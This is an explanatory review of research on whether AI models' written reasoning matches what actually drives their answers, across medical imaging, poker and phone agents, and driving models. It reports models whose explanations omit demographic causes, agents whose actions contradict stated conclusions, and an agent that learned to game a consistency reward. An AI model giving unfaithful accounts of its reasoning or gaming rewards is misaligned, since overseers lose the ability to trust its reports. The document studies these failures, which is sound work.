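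The study of CheXzero shows why deleting race from a patient's notes may not hide it. A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's activations identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did little better than chance. CheXzero writes no explanation that could be checked for faithfulness.

These comparisons involve different patients, whose illnesses may also have differed in severity. The groups in which CheXzero missed more disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. A model would produce this pattern if it treated disease as less likely in those groups, and disease often is less likely in young adults.

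### A reasonable prior or a bias?

Disease rates differ between groups. As Vohra points out, melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. A doctor may reasonably take this into account, so a shift in diagnosis alone doesn't show bias. Vohra doesn't claim to separate bias from reasonable use of disease rates.

The size of the shifts is still hard to defend. Most moles are harmless, even in older white men, so naming melanoma 94% of the time doesn't match any realistic disease rate. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a system reflecting true disease rates would still be uncertain about individual patients.

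A better test keeps the image fixed and varies the description. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the disease rates in two groups, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the probabilities that the model should give after seeing the same image. If the image is equally strong evidence in both groups, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} = \frac{q_1/(1-q_1)}{q_2/(1-q_2)}.$$

Suppose melanoma accounts for 5% of the growths that a clinic photographs in one group and 1% in another. The table shows the correct probability of melanoma for three images, where "20 times" means that the image is 20 times as likely if the growth is a melanoma than if it is not.

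| Strength of the image as evidence | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 5% | 1% |
| 20 times | 51% | 17% |
| 2,000 times | 99% | 95% |

Differences in disease rates between groups should affect a diagnosis much more when the image is unclear than when it is conclusive. If a model diagnoses melanoma from a conclusive photograph when the patient is described as white, but a harmless growth when only that description changes, disease rates can't justify the change. A shift that goes against the known rates, or is much larger than they imply, also suggests bias. The evaluator should first calibrate the model's probabilities, because overconfidence exaggerates legitimate shifts too, and should use rates for patients like the clinic's, which may differ from national figures.

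Another approach is to change the disease rates in the examples given to the model. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) included example photographs with their diagnoses in the prompt. When the examples showed more cancer in one skin-tone group, the models predicted more cancer in that group, by up to 30 percentage points. Even when the cancer rate was the same in both groups, GPT-4o came to predict cancer about 10 points more often on dark skin. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with a gap of about 20 points, which shrank only slightly.

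Equal rates in the examples make a prior a less likely explanation for these gaps. But each group had only about 52 test photographs, so a 10-point gap is about five photographs. The photographs also showed different growths, and editing the skin tone in a single photograph wouldn't fully solve that problem, because redness and dark pigment look different on different skin.

A model that relies on a disease rate should give that rate as a reason in its explanation so that a doctor can verify it. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) gave models only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex and asked about diabetes. Some of one model's explanations described diabetes as more common in white people and others described it as more common in Black people, so the model wasn't applying a stable prior about the rates.

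In hiring, even an accurate prior can be the wrong basis for a decision. Men earn more than women on average, so a model guessing strangers' salaries from photographs might guess higher for men. That average doesn't justify recommending a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same biography.

### Comparing the concepts a model names with those that matter

A matched pair tests one suspected cause. Matton and colleagues extend the method to all the main concepts in a question, such as age, sex and skills. A language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. With $x$ for the question, $Y$ for the answer and $V$ for the alternative values of concept $C$, the concept's effect is

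$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the change does not affect the distribution of answers, and grows as the distributions before and after the change differ more. Matton and colleagues also measure how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across concepts, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers.

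In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say which man is incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | Named | GPT-3.5: effect | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| The event | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Each man's wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |
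| Faithfulness score | −0.34 | | 0.72 | |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was no clearer. Mentioning wealth apparently made the models more cautious, perhaps because of safety training. So a model's explanation for abstaining can be as incomplete as its explanation for a diagnosis.

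A good overall score can also hide an omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, but its explanations almost never gave wealth as a reason, even though wealth had a substantial effect on its answers. Checking for group bias therefore requires looking at the result for that concept as well as the overall score.

On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the models rarely mentioned them in their explanations. The mismatch between what the explanations cited and what affected the answers mostly involved clinical evidence. In one case, Claude always cited a patient's vital signs, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited her mental state, which had the largest effect.

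These tests used only text. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) applies a similar idea to images by editing each visual feature that an explanation cites, then checking whether the answer and the explanation change to match. This can expose a cited feature that had no effect, but it can't find a cause that the explanation left out. An evaluator who suspects that a patient's race affected the answer still has to vary it separately if the explanation doesn't mention it.

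## Editing the reasoning behind a diagnosis or an agent's action

Planted cues and changes of race or sex test whether an explanation leaves out a cause, but not whether the explanation itself influenced the decision. An evaluator can test that by editing the explanation and having the model answer again. In the skin example, the model describes an irregular border and uneven colour and then answers "melanoma". The evaluator can keep the photograph but change the description to a smooth border and even colour. If the model still answers "melanoma", its answer doesn't depend on those details of the text. If it switches to "hemangioma", the text can change the answer.

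### Running the test

The evaluator takes a question the model has already answered and saves the model's reasoning text. She changes one detail in the text that should decide the answer and leaves the rest alone. Before running the model again, she records the implied answer, the one a person would give after reading only the edited text. The model passes only if it switches to that answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether its answer changes at all.

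*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) quotes a sentence that LLaVA-Med, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, wrote about a chest image: "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". Suppose the model was asked "Is the heart enlarged?" and answered yes. The evaluator would give the model several versions of the text, always with the same image.

| Version | Text | Answer if the model uses the text |
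|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The outline of the heart looks bigger than normal here | Yes |
| Edited | The cardiac silhouette appears to be normal in the image | No |
| Filler | Neutral words of the same length, with no findings | Whatever the image supports |

Giving a model any text can change its answer, so the unedited version is the baseline. When Bhowal and colleagues gave another medical model, MedGemma, its own unedited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 80.8% to 71.8%. The paraphrase shows how often a change of wording alone changes the answer. The filler shows what happens when text with no useful content replaces the reasoning.

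After each edit, the model's answer changes to the one the edit implies, stays the same, or changes to something else. Bhowal and colleagues call these outcomes "faithful mediation", "decoupled" and "reactive-incoherent". "Followed", "unchanged" and "other" are safer names, because a model can follow an edit even if its original explanation was unfaithful.

### Two medical models

In July 2026, Bhowal and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-Med and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. Each model answered 1,000 questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, of which roughly 500 were closed-ended, and the main results cover only those. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits and the implied answers, and no radiologist checked them. The scores include only questions where the implied answer differed from the model's baseline answer.

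The researchers gave the model each edited text in two ways. In the first, they presented the text in the prompt as outside evidence and told the model to base its answer only on that evidence. In the second, they put the text where the model's own reasoning would normally go, with no sign that it came from anyone else, and the model only had to write the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med: as evidence | LLaVA-Med: as its own words | MedGemma: as evidence | MedGemma: as its own words |
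|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the edit | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Unchanged | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Other | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Changed after a paraphrase | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

Almost all the "other" cases were questions that offered two named options, such as whether an abnormality was hyperintense or hypointense (bright or dark), while the scoring software looked for "yes" or "no". On a true yes-or-no question, the third outcome can't occur because any changed answer is the implied one. So we need the paraphrase control to check that the model isn't just changing its answers at random, and the low rates in the last row show that it isn't.

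An evaluator could report that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning or mostly uses it, depending on how the reasoning is delivered. The evidence prompt included an instruction to rely only on the text, and removing that instruction made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med. For MedGemma, removing it cut the share of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9%, so some of the model's apparent use of the text was due to the instruction.

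Placing the text among the model's own words is the better test because it is closer to a normal run. But LLaVA-Med's texts averaged only 11 words, and many must have come close to stating the answer. Changing "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal" nearly gives the model a new answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" About 60% of the edits behind LLaVA-Med's 73.5% score changed whether a finding was present, so the score may mostly show that the model's final answer agrees with the sentence before it. MedGemma's texts averaged 30 words, which leaves more room for reasoning.

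### Side, severity and diagnosis

The models followed some kinds of edit much more often than others. Each cell below gives the share of edits followed when they were presented as evidence, then the share when they were presented as the model's own words, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Detail edited | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a finding | 42% / 86% (271 / 285) | 72% / 74% (160 / 171) |
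| Size | 18% / 73% (40 / 40) | 45% / 64% (58 / 63) |
| Diagnosis | 23% / 65% (26 / 26) | 67% / 56% (18 / 16) |
| Severity | 13% / 67% (8 / 9) | 57% / 50% (14 / 12) |
| Left or right | 3% / 17% (29 / 29) | 26% / 47% (38 / 38) |

The rows for severity and diagnosis include too few questions to compare the models. The left-right result is also based on small numbers, but it was the lowest in nearly every column. Even when the edited text appeared among the model's own words, LLaVA-Med followed only 5 of 29 left-right edits and MedGemma 18 of 38. A doctor who reads "left" in the explanation therefore can't assume that the answer depends on it, and mistakes about sides can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

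Bhowal and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in how the models represent left and right. Another possibility is that these edits demand an extra inference. Suppose the question is "Is there a mass in the left lung?" and the edit moves the mass from the left lung to the right. The edited text implies that the answer is no, but doesn't rule out a second mass on the left. An evaluator could check this by asking which lung contains the mass, since the edited text gives that answer directly.

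### Naming the author of the text

Bhowal and colleagues tested whether the supposed author matters by giving the models the same edited text under four labels. They left out the instruction to rely on the text. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
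| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to 14 of 388 questions. LLaVA-Med did not clearly distinguish between the two. Bhowal and colleagues attribute all the variation in LLaVA-Med's results to the label that presented the text as the model's own, but labels naming the radiologist or the student also each lowered its rate by more than 11 points compared with "Evidence".

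LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by a text in 16.0% of cases when it was told the text was its own, and in 73.5% when the text was placed where its own reasoning would be. Some closed models don't let an evaluator fill in the reasoning, and writing "you previously found" in the prompt doesn't make up for this.

### What an edit can prove

If a model follows an edit, its text can change the answer, but the original text may still have played no part in the original answer. When Bhowal and colleagues gave the models only the image and the question, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as with its unedited text on 89.5% of the questions, and MedGemma did so on 82.0%. The image was therefore enough to produce the answer in most cases. An edit that contradicts the image can override it even if the original text agreed with the image and added nothing.

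The test also leaves out the step that produced the text. With $o$ for the image and question, $z$ for the reasoning text, $z'$ for the edited text and $a$ for the answer, it compares

$$\pi(a \mid z', o) \quad\text{with}\quad \pi(a \mid z, o),$$

but $\pi(z \mid o)$, the probability of writing that text in the first place, plays no part in the comparison. A model that wrote its description because of a referral note, as in the earlier skin example, could therefore get a perfect score without ever mentioning the note.

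Edited text is also unusual input. A model shown an enlarged heart would rarely describe it as normal, and it may treat text that does so differently from its own words. Zaman and Srivastava partly avoided this problem by transplanting reasoning that the model itself had written under a hint. An evaluator could similarly sample many explanations of the same X-ray and swap in one that reached the opposite conclusion.

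A model that copied whatever it read would also score 100%. When the image is clear and the text is false, the best response is often to rely on the image. MedGemma did this to some extent, because the share of its answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3% when a grey rectangle replaced the image. But the edited texts overturned 46% of its right answers and only 31% of its wrong ones, while LLaVA-Med's rates were 32% and 31%. A model that weighed the text against the image should have changed its answer more often when the edit supported the correct one. These figures come from the prompt that told the models to rely only on the text, and they include some questions where the edit shouldn't have changed the answer, so they may understate how well the models could weigh the two.

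A text-only experiment shows how better judgement can look like lower faithfulness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose the better of two actions in simulated household tasks, rewarding correct choices. They then inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases and the trained model in 28.25%. If faithfulness were scored on these edits alone, the trained model would seem far less faithful than the original. Yet its own reasoning still had some effect, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning.

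An evaluator can add two kinds of edit to test whether a model uses the reasoning text or merely obeys it. The first corrects a mistake in the model's reasoning, and the model should follow the correction. The second changes an irrelevant detail, such as the size of the heart when the question is about a broken rib, and the answer should stay the same.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

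An agent's behaviour can fail to match its stated reasoning at two steps. The conclusion may not follow from the reasoning, as when an agent notes that a shirt is the wrong size but still concludes that it should buy it. Or the action may not follow from the conclusion, as when the agent concludes that it should stop and then taps "Buy". In June 2026, Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* measured the two steps separately, using text-only agents that played poker in a simulator.

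By Wang's more reliable measure, the agents almost always carried out their conclusions. When software guessed the conclusion from phrases such as "should raise", the action seemed to contradict it in 26.4% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the agents had to write their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's was 1.4%. The software made mistakes because free text often mentions several options, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and it picked the wrong one. But the low rates are less impressive than they look, because an agent that has just written "DECISION: call" only has to repeat the word.

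To examine the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had poker agents write down their chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot they would have to pay to stay in), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly but then called, although the rule required a raise for any chance above 0.217. Its stated reason was that the hand had only marginal strength against several opponents.

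Haiku's decision differed from the reference action in 38% of the 1,928 decisions that Wang could read in full. Wang classified 653 of these errors. Haiku misestimated the chance of winning in 37.8% of them and misapplied the stated rule in 33.4%, and the rest were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its errors. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, it misapplied the rule in 6.8% of all decisions, down from 13.9%.

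When Haiku misapplied the rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule required 99.5% of the time. Wang considers this the clearest finding, and it suggests a cause other than bad arithmetic. But any departure from "raise" counts as cautious, so the figure partly reflects how often the rule called for a raise. The rule is also crude, since a good player would consider the number of opponents, as Haiku did. Still, someone who read the numbers and the rule would have predicted the wrong action, which makes the explanation misleading in the sense illustrated by the eagles and penguins example.

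### Phone agents

A phone agent has to turn its conclusion into an exact tap, swipe or piece of text, which leaves more room for the action to go wrong. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (October 2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues measured this in six agents on three datasets of recorded phone tasks. At each step, they compared the correct action with the agent's action and with the action its reasoning implied. To identify the implied action, they gave another model the reasoning, the screenshot and any history.

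An agent's reasoning and actions can mismatch in two ways. In an execution gap, the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap, the agent acts correctly although its reasoning implies another action. Execution gaps occurred in 2–22% of steps and reasoning gaps in 2–11%. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and dataset. The table shows four of these combinations. Its last column gives the evaluating model's accuracy on a sample of steps where two people agreed about what the reasoning implied.

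| Agent and dataset | Correct actions | Execution gap | Reasoning gap | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AITZ | 76.3% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 77% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, CAGUI | 91.2% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 83% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, CAGUI | 61.0% | 21.8% | 2.9% | 79% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidControl | 76.1% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 93% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that agents usually work out what to do but often fail to carry it out. They suggest that reasoning gaps arise when an agent has learned a shortcut from the screen to the action and pays little attention to its own text.

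The evaluator's errors are large enough to cast doubt on these rates. Suppose an agent always does what its reasoning implies and is right in 70% of steps, while the evaluator misjudges 15% of steps at random. The study would report a reasoning gap of 0.7 × 15% = 10.5% and an execution gap of 0.3 × 15% = 4.5%, although the agent has neither. Random errors can't explain why execution gaps were usually more common than reasoning gaps. But the evaluator also saw the screenshot, so it may have chosen the sensible action even when the reasoning was vague or wrong. This would inflate the execution gap.

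Some mismatches between reasoning and action also make no practical difference. For example, when a user wanted to hear news podcasts, UI-TARS's reasoning was to click the back button in the top left corner, but it pressed the phone's own back button. The study counts this as a reasoning gap, though both buttons would probably have led to the same page.

If the reasoning implies one wrong action and the agent takes a different wrong action, the study records only that both were wrong and does not count the mismatch. Comparing the reasoning directly with the action would catch these cases, where a user who relies on the text is most likely to be misled about what went wrong.

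### When to speak and why

Neither the poker study nor the phone study edits the reasoning, so an agent could do well on both by choosing its action first and writing text to match. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) does change the reasoning. In this study, Qwen3-8B reads the text of a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time. Without written reasoning, the model spoke in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with reasoning.

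Mendi and Bent's results show why the filler control matters. Cutting off the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of equal length changed 40.3%, probably because losing the normal reasoning pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time. Without the filler result, the 27.7% would look like strong evidence that the model uses its text. Mendi and Bent take the difference of 12.6 percentage points as the effect of the reasoning's content. Bhowal and colleagues' radiology study has no filler control, but this matters less because its edits leave almost all of the text intact.

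Mendi and Bent also compared the model's stated reason for speaking with the reason they read from its activations. Each conversation contained one of five types of reason to step in, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. GPT-5 sorted the model's stated reasons into these types, and small classifiers predicted the type from the activations. The most informative cases were the 89 in which the stated reason differed from the one built into the conversation.

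| Activations recorded | Matched the stated reason | Matched the built-in reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 26% | 35% |
| After the reasoning | 40% | 20% |

The difference in the first row could be chance. In the second row, the activations also carry information about the text the model has just written, so the classifier may have read the stated reason from there. The result therefore doesn't show that the stated reasons were genuine. Mendi and Bent make this point themselves and suggest that the model constructs its reason while writing.

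The labels were unreliable too. Two people who sorted the same 120 texts agreed on only 38% of them, and each agreed more often with GPT-5 than with the other person. An evaluator can't tell whether a stated reason matches an internal one if people can't agree on what the stated reason is.

A classifier could predict the decision accurately from the model's activations only late in the reasoning. Before the reasoning began, its AUROC was 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 from the words of the conversation alone. The AUROC stayed at about that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. This is consistent with the model deciding while it reasons, but it would also happen if the text simply ended with "so I should stay silent" and the classifier picked that up.

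### Training for consistency

Mendi and Bent tried to train the model to rely more on its reasoning by giving a correct decision a 30% bonus if cutting off the reasoning would have changed that decision. In three training runs, the effect of the reasoning's content was 6 to 11 points, no higher than the 12.6 points before training. The bonus probably failed because it had no filler control, so the model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever the reasoning said.

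Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, rewarded a phone agent for doing what its text announced. They began by training Qwen3-VL-8B on examples, some of which were "traps", where they had hidden part of the screen or changed the instruction so that the agent should go back or stop. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$r = 0.85\,R_{\text{action}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistency}}.$$

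The first term increases as the action gets closer to the correct one. The second comes from a rule that looks for words such as "type", "click" or "go back" in the text and checks them against the action. Vague text gets a neutral score.

| Stage | Text contradicts action | Success on traps | Success on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| After training on examples | 27.6% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
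| After reinforcement learning, action reward only | 23.0% | 78.6% | 66.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, both rewards | 17.2% | 80.2% | 65.6% |

Contradictions fell by more than two-thirds, but most of the drop came from the training examples. The consistency reward accounts for the last 6 points, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The same rule determined both the reward and the score, so part of that gain may come from text that matches the rule's keywords.

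An agent can also be consistent without being useful. When Hu and colleagues rewarded consistency alone, success on ordinary steps fell to 5.7%, while success on traps stayed at 77.4%. The agent had probably learned to write that it would go back or stop, and then do so, whatever the task.

Even with both rewards, an agent could choose its action from the screenshot and then write a sentence to match. The share of contradictions would fall just as far, and the user would still get a useful, accurate announcement of the next tap. But the user couldn't assume that the reasons given before the announcement had influenced the action. An evaluator could test this by editing those reasons while keeping the screenshot fixed, and checking whether the action changes more often after training than before.

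## Comparing a driving model's stated reasons with its planned path

An evaluator can easily check whether a phone agent taps "Buy" after saying it will. A driving model's text is harder to check because the model's action is a list of positions for the next few seconds. If the model writes that it will nudge left to pass a truck, the evaluator has to decide which lists of positions count as nudging left. She also has to find out whether the sentence influenced the path, which depends partly on how the engineers connected the two.

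### How text reaches the path

In AutoVLA, a single language model writes the reasoning and then outputs special tokens that stand for short movements. It can use both the text and the camera images when choosing these tokens.

In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model writes one sentence giving a manoeuvre and its cause. A separate motion module then produces a path from the vision-language model's internal state, which covers the images as well as the sentence. ORION also has a separate module, but it receives an internal planning vector instead of the words, so the text can affect the path only by changing that vector.

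OneVL first computes a set of internal tokens. One component uses these tokens to produce the path and another uses them to write the text, so editing the text can't change the path.

These designs determine whether an explanation can affect the planned path. OneVL's text can accurately describe why the car moved, but it can't be part of the cause. In the other models, the text can influence the path, but the path can also depend directly on the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 130 driving methods and warns that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner or motion module produced the action.

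Agreement between a model's text and its path doesn't show that one caused the other. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the steering and acceleration stated in each model's reasoning with its planned path in rare situations such as road closures and accidents. Every stated action matched the path in 39% of scenarios for OneVL and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5, even though OneVL's text can't influence its path.

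### Is the reasoning a by-product?

*ORION* (2025) presents examples in which the model's path follows its reasoning as evidence of interpretability. In October 2025, Song, Huai and colleagues challenged the assumption that the reasoning produces the path in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. Their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis is that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning the path.

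To test this, Song and colleagues built about 50,000 training examples from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the path the human driver took. The researchers then trained versions of the same models with different information left out. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but leaving out the written data on the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them sharply. A version trained with neither images nor reasoning matched or beat the full version. Adding reinforcement learning did not substantially change the pattern.

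They also found that the models attended most to the written driving data while producing the path. As a quick test for other models, they propose slightly changing the stated speed or past positions and checking whether the planning score drops sharply. Some sensitivity is appropriate because a car's next position depends on its speed, but a tiny change shouldn't ruin the plan.

These experiments mainly show that learning to write reasons did little to improve driving. A model trained to write reasons might still use them, even if another model drives equally well without any. Testing this requires changing one trained model's written reasons while keeping the scene fixed.

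### Editing the text and measuring the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST compared the stated reasons of four driving models with their planned paths. The models were AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV, and ran each test with three random seeds.

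They deleted the model's text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it. They changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a template, or swapping in a decision from another scene. In one rewrite, a nudge to the left around a stopped truck became a nudge to the right.

As in the radiology study, each edit has a paraphrase as its control. With $a$ for the original path, $a_{\text{edit}}$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ for the paths after the edit and the paraphrase, and $D$ for the average distance between matching points on two paths, the effect of an edit is

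$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a).$$

The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
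| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's planned paths more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. Both models' planning apparently depends on having some text before the path, and much less on the content of that text.

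Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the path almost no more than paraphrasing it did, while all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The text can therefore influence the path, even though the model hardly needs it to produce its usual path.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the largest effect is small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision has an effect of 0.639 m, about 19% of the 3.28 m effect of blanking the cameras.

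Whether 19% is weak depends on how far the edit should move the path. If the original text has the car pass half a metre left of the lane's centre and the edited text has it pass half a metre right, following the new text perfectly would move the path by at most about 1 m, or 30% of the camera effect. But if the edit changes "stop" to "keep going", the path should move by tens of metres, and a shift of 0.6 m would mean that the edit had little effect. An average over both kinds of edit can't separate these cases. The distance also has no direction, so a path that moves the wrong way counts as much as one that moves the right way. A better score would be the share of edits after which the car does what the new text says.

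The general limits of testing a model by editing its reasoning also apply to driving. For example, the model may be right to ignore false text when the camera images contradict it.

### Removing the object that the model cited

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene. If a model gave a stopped truck as its reason, for example, they used an image editor to erase the truck, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view. They then had the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

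The new text never described the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck erased, its stated plan was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same.

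The study doesn't report how often this happened. The text stopped mentioning the truck, but this doesn't show that the truck caused the original path. For that, the path would have to change more when the editor removes the truck than when it redraws the images and leaves the truck in place.

### Does the car go the way it says?

Manalu and colleagues used unaltered text and images for their last test. They selected scenes in which the model said it would move left or right, then checked whether the planned path ended to the left or right of its starting line.

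| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

On DriveLM, the median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 m apart, while Alpamayo-1.5's were 0.01 m apart. Manalu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction gives almost no information about where its path goes.

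However, the sideways endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge. A car that moves left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane before the path ends. Bends are an even bigger problem. At 10 m/s, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path covers 64 m. On a gentle bend with a radius of 300 m, just following the road moves the car about 64² / (2 × 300) ≈ 7 m sideways, far more than any nudge within a lane. If most nudges happened on bends like this, and the road bent left as often as right regardless of the nudge's direction, a model whose path always matched its stated nudge would score about 50%.

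Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, describe a real example. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning was that it would nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into its lane. Its path ended 6.58 m to the right of its initial heading, so the endpoint test would count this as a contradiction. But the lane bent right, and the car did nudge left within it by 1.5 m, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left.

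Yu and colleagues had people compare 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's texts with its paths. They first set aside 50 unreliable texts, most of which misdescribed the scene. The path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. This figure isn't directly comparable with 46%, because it includes decisions such as stopping and keeping a distance, and excludes the unreliable texts. Still, it shows that people who can see the road find much more agreement than the endpoint test measures.

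The choice of measure also affects automatic checks. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the 100 pairs from raw positions, it caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. With positions relative to the lane, it caught 21 and raised 4 false alarms. Catching mismatches may also improve safety, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

The endpoint test suits AutoVLA better because paths 7 m apart probably include many real turns. But AutoVLA's high score doesn't mean that its text determines its path. The model also receives a driving instruction, and both the text and the path may follow it. This would explain why text and path agree 93% of the time on DriveLM even though editing the text's meaning barely changes the path.

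*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's text agreed well with its actions but had no causal effect on them, while Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed poorly with its actions but did affect them. An evaluator who measured only agreement would wrongly rank ORION above Alpamayo 1.5.

When a model's text and path disagree, the text may be better. Wagner and colleagues tested this by converting the stated actions into a path with a simple model of how a car moves. This improved planning for eight of ten driving models. For AutoVLA, the stated actions were better in 86% of disagreements, excluding ties, though its own paths were very poor on this dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, they were better in only 46%, so making that model follow its text would make it drive slightly worse.

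### Do models know which objects matter?

A stated reason can also be wrong about the scene. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, published in September, test whether models can tell which objects affect the car. Suppose a car is driving through a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right shoulder. The benchmark puts each of these objects in a different category:

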